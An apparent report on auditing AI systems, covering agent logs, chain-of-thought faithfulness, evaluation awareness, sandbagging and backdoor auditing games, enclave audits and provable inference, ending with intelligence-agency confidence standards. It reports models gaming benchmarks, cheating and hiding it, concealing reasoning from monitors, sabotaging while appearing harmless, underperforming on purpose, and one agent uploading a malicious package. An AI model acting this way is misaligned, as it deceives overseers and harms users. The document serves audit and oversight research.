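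Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. A search is far more useful than a random sample for events this rare. The four incidents involved seven runs, and a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would almost certainly have included none of them. But the rule of three doesn't apply to a search, and the strength of this evidence depends on how many incidents the scan would miss. It is encouraging that the search found all four known incidents, but four is a small number to test it on.

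An auditor who wants a bound should ask for a complete list of runs and compare its length with an independent count, such as one taken from the model provider's bills. The auditor, rather than the company, should then choose which runs to read.

### What logs reveal that scores hide

Companies often offer test scores in place of traces. A score usually records only whether each run succeeded, so very different runs can look the same. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that get the same score for failing a task, one through a small syntax error and the other by deleting an entire branch of the code.

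*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent, a tool for searching agents' logs with language models, to look for behaviour that accuracy figures miss, and found shortcuts, attempts to game the tests and recurring kinds of failure. According to Kirgis and colleagues, some web-browsing agents went to Hugging Face and opened the dataset that the test questions came from. Some customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount.

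Scores can also make a system look worse than it is. Kirgis and colleagues searched τ-Bench Airline for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially ones where more capable agents did worse. They had language models read the logs and judge whether each answer deserved to pass, then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were flawed. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. An agent's score is the share of tasks it completes in all five of five attempts. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

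Removing tasks that nearly every agent fails always raises the average, so the doubling alone doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty. The two averages imply that agents scored under 2% on the removed tasks, which could also have happened if those tasks were merely hard. The case for removing them depends on the logs and the manual checks, because scores alone can't distinguish a broken task from a difficult one.

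Reading logs at scale is expensive and usually means trusting a language model to judge another model, which brings back some of the problems of automatic grading. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that reading existing logs costs less than running more tests. Their reply is persuasive for behaviours that leave a plain record, such as deleting a database, but less so for judgments about an agent's intentions, because the evidence for those is mostly the agent's written reasoning.

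### What written reasoning leaves out

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tests whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

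An auditor who finds no sign of a motive in the chain of thought has only weak evidence that the motive was absent. A chain of thought that does mention a bad motive is much better evidence that the motive was present, because a model is unlikely to state a bad motive it doesn't have.

Results from 2026 point the same way. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal in ways that the developer or user did not intend or authorise. Every model it tested attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their chains of thought often did not discuss it. A complete trace would still record the models' tool calls, so an auditor has to read those as well as the reasoning.

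Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. In tests that AISI published in December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had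 expected.

The chain of thought is still useful to auditors. In another set of tests, AISI looked at runs in which a model had already reasoned about sabotage and was continuing with it. In 65% of these cases, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. An auditor would have needed the reasoning as well as the finished work to catch this. Companies don't always provide the reasoning. For an earlier study, AISI had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

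Anthropic's mistake in July 2026 shows how a model's reasoning can mislead even an investigator with full access. In one of its four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Its chain of thought repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and Anthropic at first reported that the model had believed this. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

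Anthropic changed its mind after further experiments. Researchers edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from those points. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue the task. An automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the transcript raised no alarm because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. An auditor with only the trace could have questioned the model's account, but could not have run these experiments without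 access to the model.

### When models suspect a test

Many of an auditor's traces come from tests rather than real use, and a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In an AISI test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

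A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 used information from inside the model to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates which way, or how far, this awareness pushes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

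In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations from real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products behave better than tests suggest, and the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched the two kinds of situation. Even so, an auditor who worries that models behave better when they suspect a test can't assume that test results overstate safety.

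More realistic tests might reduce the problem. AISI researchers built simulated tasks set inside an AI company to see whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the four models tested were close to chance at telling these tasks from records of real use. Those models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are much less capable than Mythos 5.2, so the result may not hold for current systems.

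A random sample of real traces is better than a set of tests for estimating how often something happens in ordinary use. But dangerous situations may be too rare for the sample to include any, and then the auditor has to create them. The report should state which kind of trace the auditor used and how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test. For example, a report could say, "We found no failures in 300 simulated complaints, and in 120 of them the assistant's reasoning mentioned a possible test." The second figure gives readers a reason to be cautious about the first.

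## What do weights add, and can they be tested without being handed over?

With a model's weights, an auditor can read its internal activity and retrain it, which traces alone don't allow. Experiments suggest that access to weights helps much more with some audit questions than with others, and that it doesn't guarantee finding a behaviour someone has deliberately hidden. A company can let an auditor test its weights without handing them over, by running the test in sealed hardware or by supplying a cryptographic proof of which model ran.

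### Searching for a planted behaviour

Researchers can test auditing methods with an auditing game, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and they had trained it to conceal this. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

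This result favours deeper access, but only one team had restricted access, and it may have failed for other reasons. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. An auditor who can search the training data might work out what the model learned from it without looking inside the model.

In a harder game, auditors did badly even with access to the model's internals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test run by researchers at AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. A sandbagging model conceals its true capabilities so that evaluators underestimate them. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on certain tests, and the other three were benign but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to work out which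 were which.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, which are small programs trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. Another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further helped it identify the sandbagging model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

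Transcripts and prompts failed to expose the sandbagging models because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked like ordinary incompetence. The probes did better, correctly signalling deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also gave false positives on the benign models' odd habits.

Retraining was the most useful method. When researchers trained the sandbagging models on a single correct answer from a test, the models performed at their full ability on that test. But the same training sometimes improved the benign models too. Retraining can therefore help an auditor learn how capable a model is, but an improvement doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging.

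Taylor and colleagues tested one blue team on ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, which is too few to estimate success rates precisely. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that underperforms by accident or by its own choice could be easier or harder to catch.

### When inside access helps an AI auditor

Human auditing games are slow, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models to test it on. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, using two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and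 the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to 52–58%, and none used the target model's internals. Each relied on a second AI model to write many varied prompts in an unusual format, such as raw text for the target model to continue. These tools need more control over the input than a chat window gives, so an auditor who can't get the weights should at least ask for that control.

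Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that read or changed the model's activations, with mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool, which shifts a model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

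Some of the poor results may be due to the agent. In one case, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts pointed to the right subject, but the agent asked only general questions about it and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have followed up better, and current models are well ahead of Haiku 4.5. On the other hand, behaviours that researchers plant with a small amount of extra training may be easier to find inside a model than ones that develop gradually. All the main results come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

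These success rates help to show how much an auditor learns from an unsuccessful search. On the hardest group of models, the agent succeeded in an average of 22.2% of runs. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, searches for it with a method that would find it 22% of the time, and finds nothing. If the method never raises false alarms, the chance falls only to about 16%:

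(0.20 × 0.78) / (0.20 × 0.78 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16

With a method that succeeds 58% of the time, it would fall to about 10%. An auditor who reports an unsuccessful search should therefore say how often the same method finds planted behaviours in comparable models.

### Trading access for data and compute

An audit can be improved without more access. Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries, and computing power together. Their auditor was a small neural network, which they also call a probe, and they measured its computing power by its size.

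They began with questions whose answers they already knew. For every combination of the three resources, they trained the probe 64 times and recorded its accuracy. They then drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits, like contour lines on a map. If a curve joins a point with much access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, the auditor can trade one for the other. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't help.

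| Task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Queries and computing power |
| Detect answers that came from a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access |
| Detect a language model's lies | 4 models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one internal layer |

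The fairness measure was the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of the other's, the gap is 0.15. More access reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

Access to the model's internals mattered little because the gap in approval rates is defined by the model's outputs. The auditor can already see these, and the main problem is collecting enough of them. Suppose an auditor submits n random applications, half from each group, and compares the approval rates. The standard error of the estimated gap is at most 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 applications and 0.01 for 10,000. For estimating the gap, 10,000 black-box queries would be far more useful than 100 queries with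 access to the model's internals.

A dishonest company might manipulate its answer to an auditor's query by returning the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues simulated this by substituting the answer to a similar input, chosen so that the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

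A probe given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 however many queries it had, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input it came from. Adding the raw number behind each answer raised the score by 0.08 on average, and adding the last internal layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps information that later layers lose. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

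Even with every layer, the average score rises only to about 0.7, which is too low to accuse a company based on one answer. The company also has to pass on the internal values that go with the substituted answer. It could try to fake those too, although faking several layers consistently is harder than changing a yes to a no.

In tests of lie detection in language models, most of the benefit came from the internal layer nearest the output. It added 0.13 to the score on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but 0.08 for Gemma, so a rule about access that suits one company's model could be too strict or too lax for another's.

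### Unfamiliar lies

Goyal and colleagues trained these probes on one kind of lie, in which the system prompt told the model to deceive, then tested them on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew something. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing.

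More access sometimes made this worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an internal layer contains many details specific to one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive, and that a probe can learn to recognise those details instead of recognising lies in general. A short summary of the probabilities behind the model's words contains fewer of these details, and for one kind of lie, probes using it generalised better than probes using internal layers. More training data could hurt for the same reason. It lowered the scores of probes using internal layers by about 0.02 on average when they were tested on unfamiliar lies.

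An auditor of a deployed system will usually face unfamiliar lies, because nobody has a large collection of verified examples of that system lying in ordinary use. The score of 0.67 is therefore a better guide than 0.99 to what an auditor can expect.

These experiments have important limits. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks each had only five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters, whereas a frontier model has billions or more. The lie-detection task used much larger models, but tested them on benchmark questions instead of real use. The probes also couldn't adapt each query to the last answer, as a human auditor would. Access here meant seeing a model's internal values, so the experiments didn't measure what an auditor gains from retraining the model or reading its training data, which are two of the main reasons to ask for more than a query interface.

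### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Some planted flaws are undetectable by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the model's answer by altering the input very slightly. For example, a dishonest supplier could sell a bank a loan model and then sell applicants a small change to their forms that guarantees approval.

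Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can hide such a backdoor in any classifier from an auditor who can only send queries. Even if the auditor can also query a clean version of the same model, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the two differ. For certain simple types of model, they also prove that even an auditor with the weights, the architecture and the training data can't efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

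The proofs rest on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. The result for auditors who have the weights covers only those simple types, not the large language models that most current audits concern. The proofs also deal with backdoors planted by a malicious trainer, so they don't imply that accidental flaws are equally hard to find. But an auditor who suspects the company that trained the model can't rule out a backdoor by testing, however long the tests run.

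Further training removed sandbagging in the auditing game, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some of their backdoors survive it. The auditor could instead verify how the company trained the model, but for some of the backdoors this would mean checking even the random numbers used in training.

A backdoor of this kind wouldn't invalidate an upper bound on failures in ordinary use, such as one from the rule of three, because ordinary users would almost never trigger it. The bound doesn't apply to someone who has the key, so an auditor could write, "We found no failures in 3,000 random conversations, and our tests could not exclude a deliberately planted backdoor."

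### Testing a model in a sealed environment

An auditor can sometimes test an artifact without seeing it. One way is to run the test in an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed an audit that runs in one (*Attestable Audits*, 2025).

The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the test questions. The auditor then loads these into the enclave in encrypted form, and the company does the same with its model, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score. It then uses a key that the hardware maker built into the chip to sign a record linking the score to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. The record goes into a public log. If the company later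 serves the model from an enclave too, customers can check that the model answering them has the fingerprint in the log.

In their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard tests on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, and was about a hundred times slower. Most of the extra cost came from running the model in an enclave without a graphics chip. They expect an enclave with one to cost about five times as much as ordinary use, though models that need several chips would still be difficult to test this way.

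The prototype also had to use a compressed model to save memory. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the full model 58.9%. The enclave can prove that a company derived the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. If the company serves the full model, an auditor should state that the score is for the compressed one.

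Readers of the result also have to trust the hardware. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that readers rely on the chip maker's keys and internal software and on the chip's resistance to attack, and that the method isn't available on some of the specialised chips AI companies use. Schnabl and colleagues themselves cite several published attacks on enclaves. They suggest running the audit on hardware from more than one maker so that each reader can choose which to trust, but each extra enclave is another place where someone might steal the model.

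### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a company can use one to prove which model produced a response. The company first publishes a commitment, a code that binds it to one specific model without revealing the weights. It can then prove that a given response came from that model, and anyone with the commitment can check the proof.

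An outside evaluator using black-box tests can't normally confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proving which version is running would address this weakness, and *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from FAR.AI, describes such proof as technically feasible and commercially useful. Companies have their own reason to want it, because it would also reveal if an attacker or an employee had tampered with a model.

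Anthropic released its prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec reports that the company needs about 39 minutes to commit to the model, and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end chip can then produce proofs at about 110 tokens a second. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds.

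Proving that a response came from a given model takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing it, and about 94 times when the system is busiest. That is too much computation for every response but could be practical for an audit. An auditor could pick 300 responses at random after the company has sent them to customers, and ask for a proof of each. If the responses average 1,024 tokens, one chip could produce all the proofs in about 47 minutes. If every proof is valid, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the share of responses that came from some other model.

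A failed proof would be harder to interpret. Song points out that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas companies serve models using rounded decimals. The two versions sometimes choose different words, especially in long texts, and when they do, an honest company can't produce a proof. Song has a competing design to promote, but this difference matters to any auditor who might treat a missing proof as a sign of cheating.

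FlashProve's software also needs checking. The team used Lean, a proof assistant, to verify the mathematical properties of its protocol. But the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the working code are separate, and Anthropic doesn't promise that they match.

### Reading a proof closely

Song's design, FlashProve-Next, works with models as companies serve them. It avoids much of the overhead by checking a random sample of the computation behind each response. The company's commitment also covers hidden prompts, so an auditor could detect that a system prompt had changed without reading the prompt. Song has tested parts of the design on models with up to 30 billion parameters, and some of its security proofs are unfinished.

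The proof checks only a sample of the computation, so it can miss some cheating. If a share s of the computation is wrong and the system checks k random pieces, the chance of catching at least one error is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. A company can retry in private, so k has to be large enough to defeat an enormous number of attempts. At the default settings, the system makes 315 checks and is designed to catch a company that gets half or more of the computation wrong, but not to guarantee catching one that gets less wrong. Lowering this threshold to a tenth would require 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the default is enough to catch common ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model for a whole response. Still, "the company proved that its model produced this response" would overstate what the default settings establish.

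| Method | What it can prove | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave audit | A model with a known fingerprint got this score on this test | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to attack |
| FlashProve | The whole-number version of the committed model produced this response | The cryptography, and a match between the code and the verified protocol |
| FlashProve-Next | The company has a record of the committed model producing this response, with errors below a stated threshold | The cryptography, and the company's published limits on rounding errors |

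These methods could close the gap that Goyal and colleagues simulated, in which a company passes off the answer to one input as the answer to another. A valid proof ties the response to both the request and the model. But the proof would still be valid if the committed model contained a backdoor or a hidden behaviour.

A proof also can't establish that a test was good. Suppose a shop's assistant passes all 300 questions in an enclave audit, and every question is about opening hours. The enclave would correctly prove that the model passed, but nobody would have tested whether it pays improper refunds. Schnabl and colleagues' design releases only an overall score, so even with better questions, the auditor couldn't read the logs to check whether the questions were broken or the model had taken a shortcut. A fixed program also can't follow up a surprising answer as a human investigator would.

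Publishing the questions would let readers judge the test, but it would also let the company train its model to pass. Schnabl and colleagues keep the questions secret to prevent this. The auditor's report should therefore describe what kinds of question the test contained, how many of each, and who chose the questions. Readers would still have to take the auditor's word for how good the questions were.

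## How do intelligence agencies state confidence when evidence is missing?

Intelligence agencies often have to judge governments and armed groups that hide evidence from them. US and British analysts follow written rules that separate how likely a claim is to be true from how good the evidence for it is. An auditor who lacks some of a company's artifacts also has to report on both.

### Putting numbers on words

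In 1951, US analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent had meant about a 65 percent chance of an attack, but the official had assumed a much lower one. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

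US analysts now choose from a fixed scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The document is usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence developed the first version in the early 2000s.

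| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
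| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales sometimes give the same probability different labels. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so an auditor who borrows these words has to specify the scale. British analysts prefer words to bare numbers because most of their judgments aren't based on quantitative data, and "55%" would look too precise. Their guidance also discourages phrases such as "might happen", which suggest a judgment without stating it.

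### Confidence as a separate judgment

In ICD 203, "confidence" refers to the grounds for an estimate, which are separate from the likelihood being estimated. Suppose two auditors each think there is a 60% chance that a shop's AI assistant has paid an improper refund. If one has read thousands of traces and found several ambiguous cases, while the other has seen only an architecture description, the first has much better grounds for the same estimate.

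Analysts can describe their confidence as high, moderate or low, but they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could easily sound like a prediction that no attack will happen. The analyst should instead write, "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source."

Analysts don't always follow this rule. In its 2021 assessment of the origins of COVID-19, the U.S. intelligence community reported that most agencies "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered".

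ICD 203 doesn't define the three levels, but the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US agencies, prints definitions in its reports. In its 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, high confidence generally meant the information was of high quality or the question allowed a solid judgment, though the judgment could still be wrong. Moderate confidence meant the information was plausible and came from credible sources, but wasn't good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level. Low confidence meant the information was questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or the analysts had serious concerns about their sources.

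British analysts use the same three levels and choose between them with a standard evaluation tool. The tool covers the information they had, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Changeability matters for AI audits too, because a system's configuration can drift. The analysts also explain in a statement where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgment and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

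### What analysts have to disclose

Besides a confidence level, ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is, whether a source was in a position to know, and whether it had a motive to mislead. They should consider whether the target is hiding or faking evidence. They should also identify important gaps, explain how these affect the judgment, and work with the people who collect intelligence to fill them.

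Analysts have to distinguish information from assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap in the evidence, they should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They should assess other plausible explanations and, where appropriate, list indicators, which are observations that would change their judgment. If they have changed their minds since an earlier report, they should explain why.

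For example, analysts might conclude from satellite photographs of an idle factory that a country has stopped making a chemical weapon. This assumes that the country has no other factory. If it has another, the photographs are nearly worthless as evidence. Deliveries of a key ingredient to another site would indicate that the judgment was wrong.

The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), named for the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, has similar rules. It adds that each judgment should be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a likelihood and a timeframe, so that someone can later check whether it was right. Analysts also keep a fully referenced version of each report, with the main evidence for each judgment and any important evidence against it.

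### The Iraq estimate

Many of these rules respond to failures in the US intelligence community's October 2002 estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, issued five months before the invasion of Iraq. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most thought it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

The estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes gave confidence levels in a separate list, which a US congressman reprinted in the Congressional Record (King, 2003, *Key Judgments*). The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed banned weapons and was continuing its programmes, and that they were failing to detect parts of those programmes. They had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. The entries under "low confidence" were open questions, such as when Saddam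 Hussein would use his weapons, rather than claims that could be true or false.

A presidential commission later called the main assessments "all wrong". According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, postwar investigators in Iraq found no evidence that the country had tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991, no stockpiles of biological weapons, and no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons. Almost all the information about mobile biological weapons facilities had come from one source, code-named "Curveball", who had made it up.

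The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq, which had previously used chemical weapons and deceived international inspectors. In 1990 analysts had made the opposite mistake. They had not detected a coordinated nuclear weapons programme, so they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer to having one.

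By 2002, analysts had gone from suspecting that Iraq had weapons to presuming it, and were in effect demanding evidence that it did not. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes that most agencies believed were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated this as a cover story. They read even contradictory evidence as support, so almost nothing could have changed their minds.

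The agencies admitted in the estimate that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, judging the evidence inadequate to conclude that Iraq had launched a coherent effort to restart its nuclear programme. But the agencies still claimed high confidence in their most important judgments, and the commission faulted them for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. An auditor would make the same mistake by listing the missing artifacts in an appendix and then writing the conclusion as though they didn't matter.

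### Undefined levels

In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring agencies to express uncertainty or confidence properly, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007. Senior readers were still confusing confidence with likelihood, so in 2013 a senior official told analysts to put the two in separate statements. That instruction became part of ICD 203 in 2015.

A National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI (2024) released under the Freedom of Information Act, argues that these reforms did not work. It covers information up to April 2019. Its main criticism is that ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels. Most agencies adopted the National Intelligence Council's three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to source quality, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Two agencies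 could therefore assign different confidence levels to a judgment based on the same evidence.

The paper also describes an apparent default to "moderate" in most reports. If so, readers learn very little from the level. An analyst who chooses "moderate" avoids the embarrassment of a mistaken "high" and the awkward questions that follow a "low". An auditor with an unhappy client would feel similar pressures.

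The university's researchers doubt that likelihood and confidence are as separate as the rules suggest. In an invented example, they find it plausible to judge with moderate confidence that a country called Sylvania will "probably" invade its neighbour, but nonsensical to judge with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade. They say the agencies could improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing, and call for more research before the agencies choose.

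### Splitting confidence into three

*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) describes a case that combined near-certainty with low confidence, a supposedly nonsensical pairing. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush about a Syrian nuclear reactor. Hayden was virtually certain that it belonged to a weapons programme, but he gave the judgment only low confidence because the CIA had found no other parts of such a programme. Bush's policy required an imminent threat, which was hard to claim on the basis of a low-confidence judgment, so he decided not to attack the reactor.

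Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" combines several ideas that agencies should report separately. One is the reliability of the evidence, meaning how far a judgment depends on evidence about the case rather than on what the analyst already believed. A doctor may be almost certain that a patient doesn't have a rare disease because few people have it. After several tests, the doctor may be just as certain, but with far more reliable evidence. Hayden's judgment resembled the doctor's before the tests, so he could reasonably be almost certain and still report low confidence.

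Another factor is the range of reasonable opinion, meaning how far informed people could disagree about the likelihood. When US officials were deciding whether to raid a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95%, while deputy director Michael Morell put it at 60%. Morell explained to President Barack Obama that the failure in Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

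Finally, responsiveness to new information is how much analysts expect their judgment to change if they keep investigating with the time and resources available. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that a safeguard works. The auditor may already have all the useful evidence and find it mixed. Or the auditor may expect a missing log to move the estimate to either 90% or 30%, with equal chances:

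0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

If a customer had to decide today whether to buy the system, the two estimates would usually justify the same choice. If the customer could wait, asking for the log would be worthwhile in the second case but not in the first. The search for bin Laden followed this pattern. In the autumn of 2010, Obama asked for more intelligence about the house. By the following spring, officials had run out of practical ways to learn more, and delay increased the risk that its occupants would leave.

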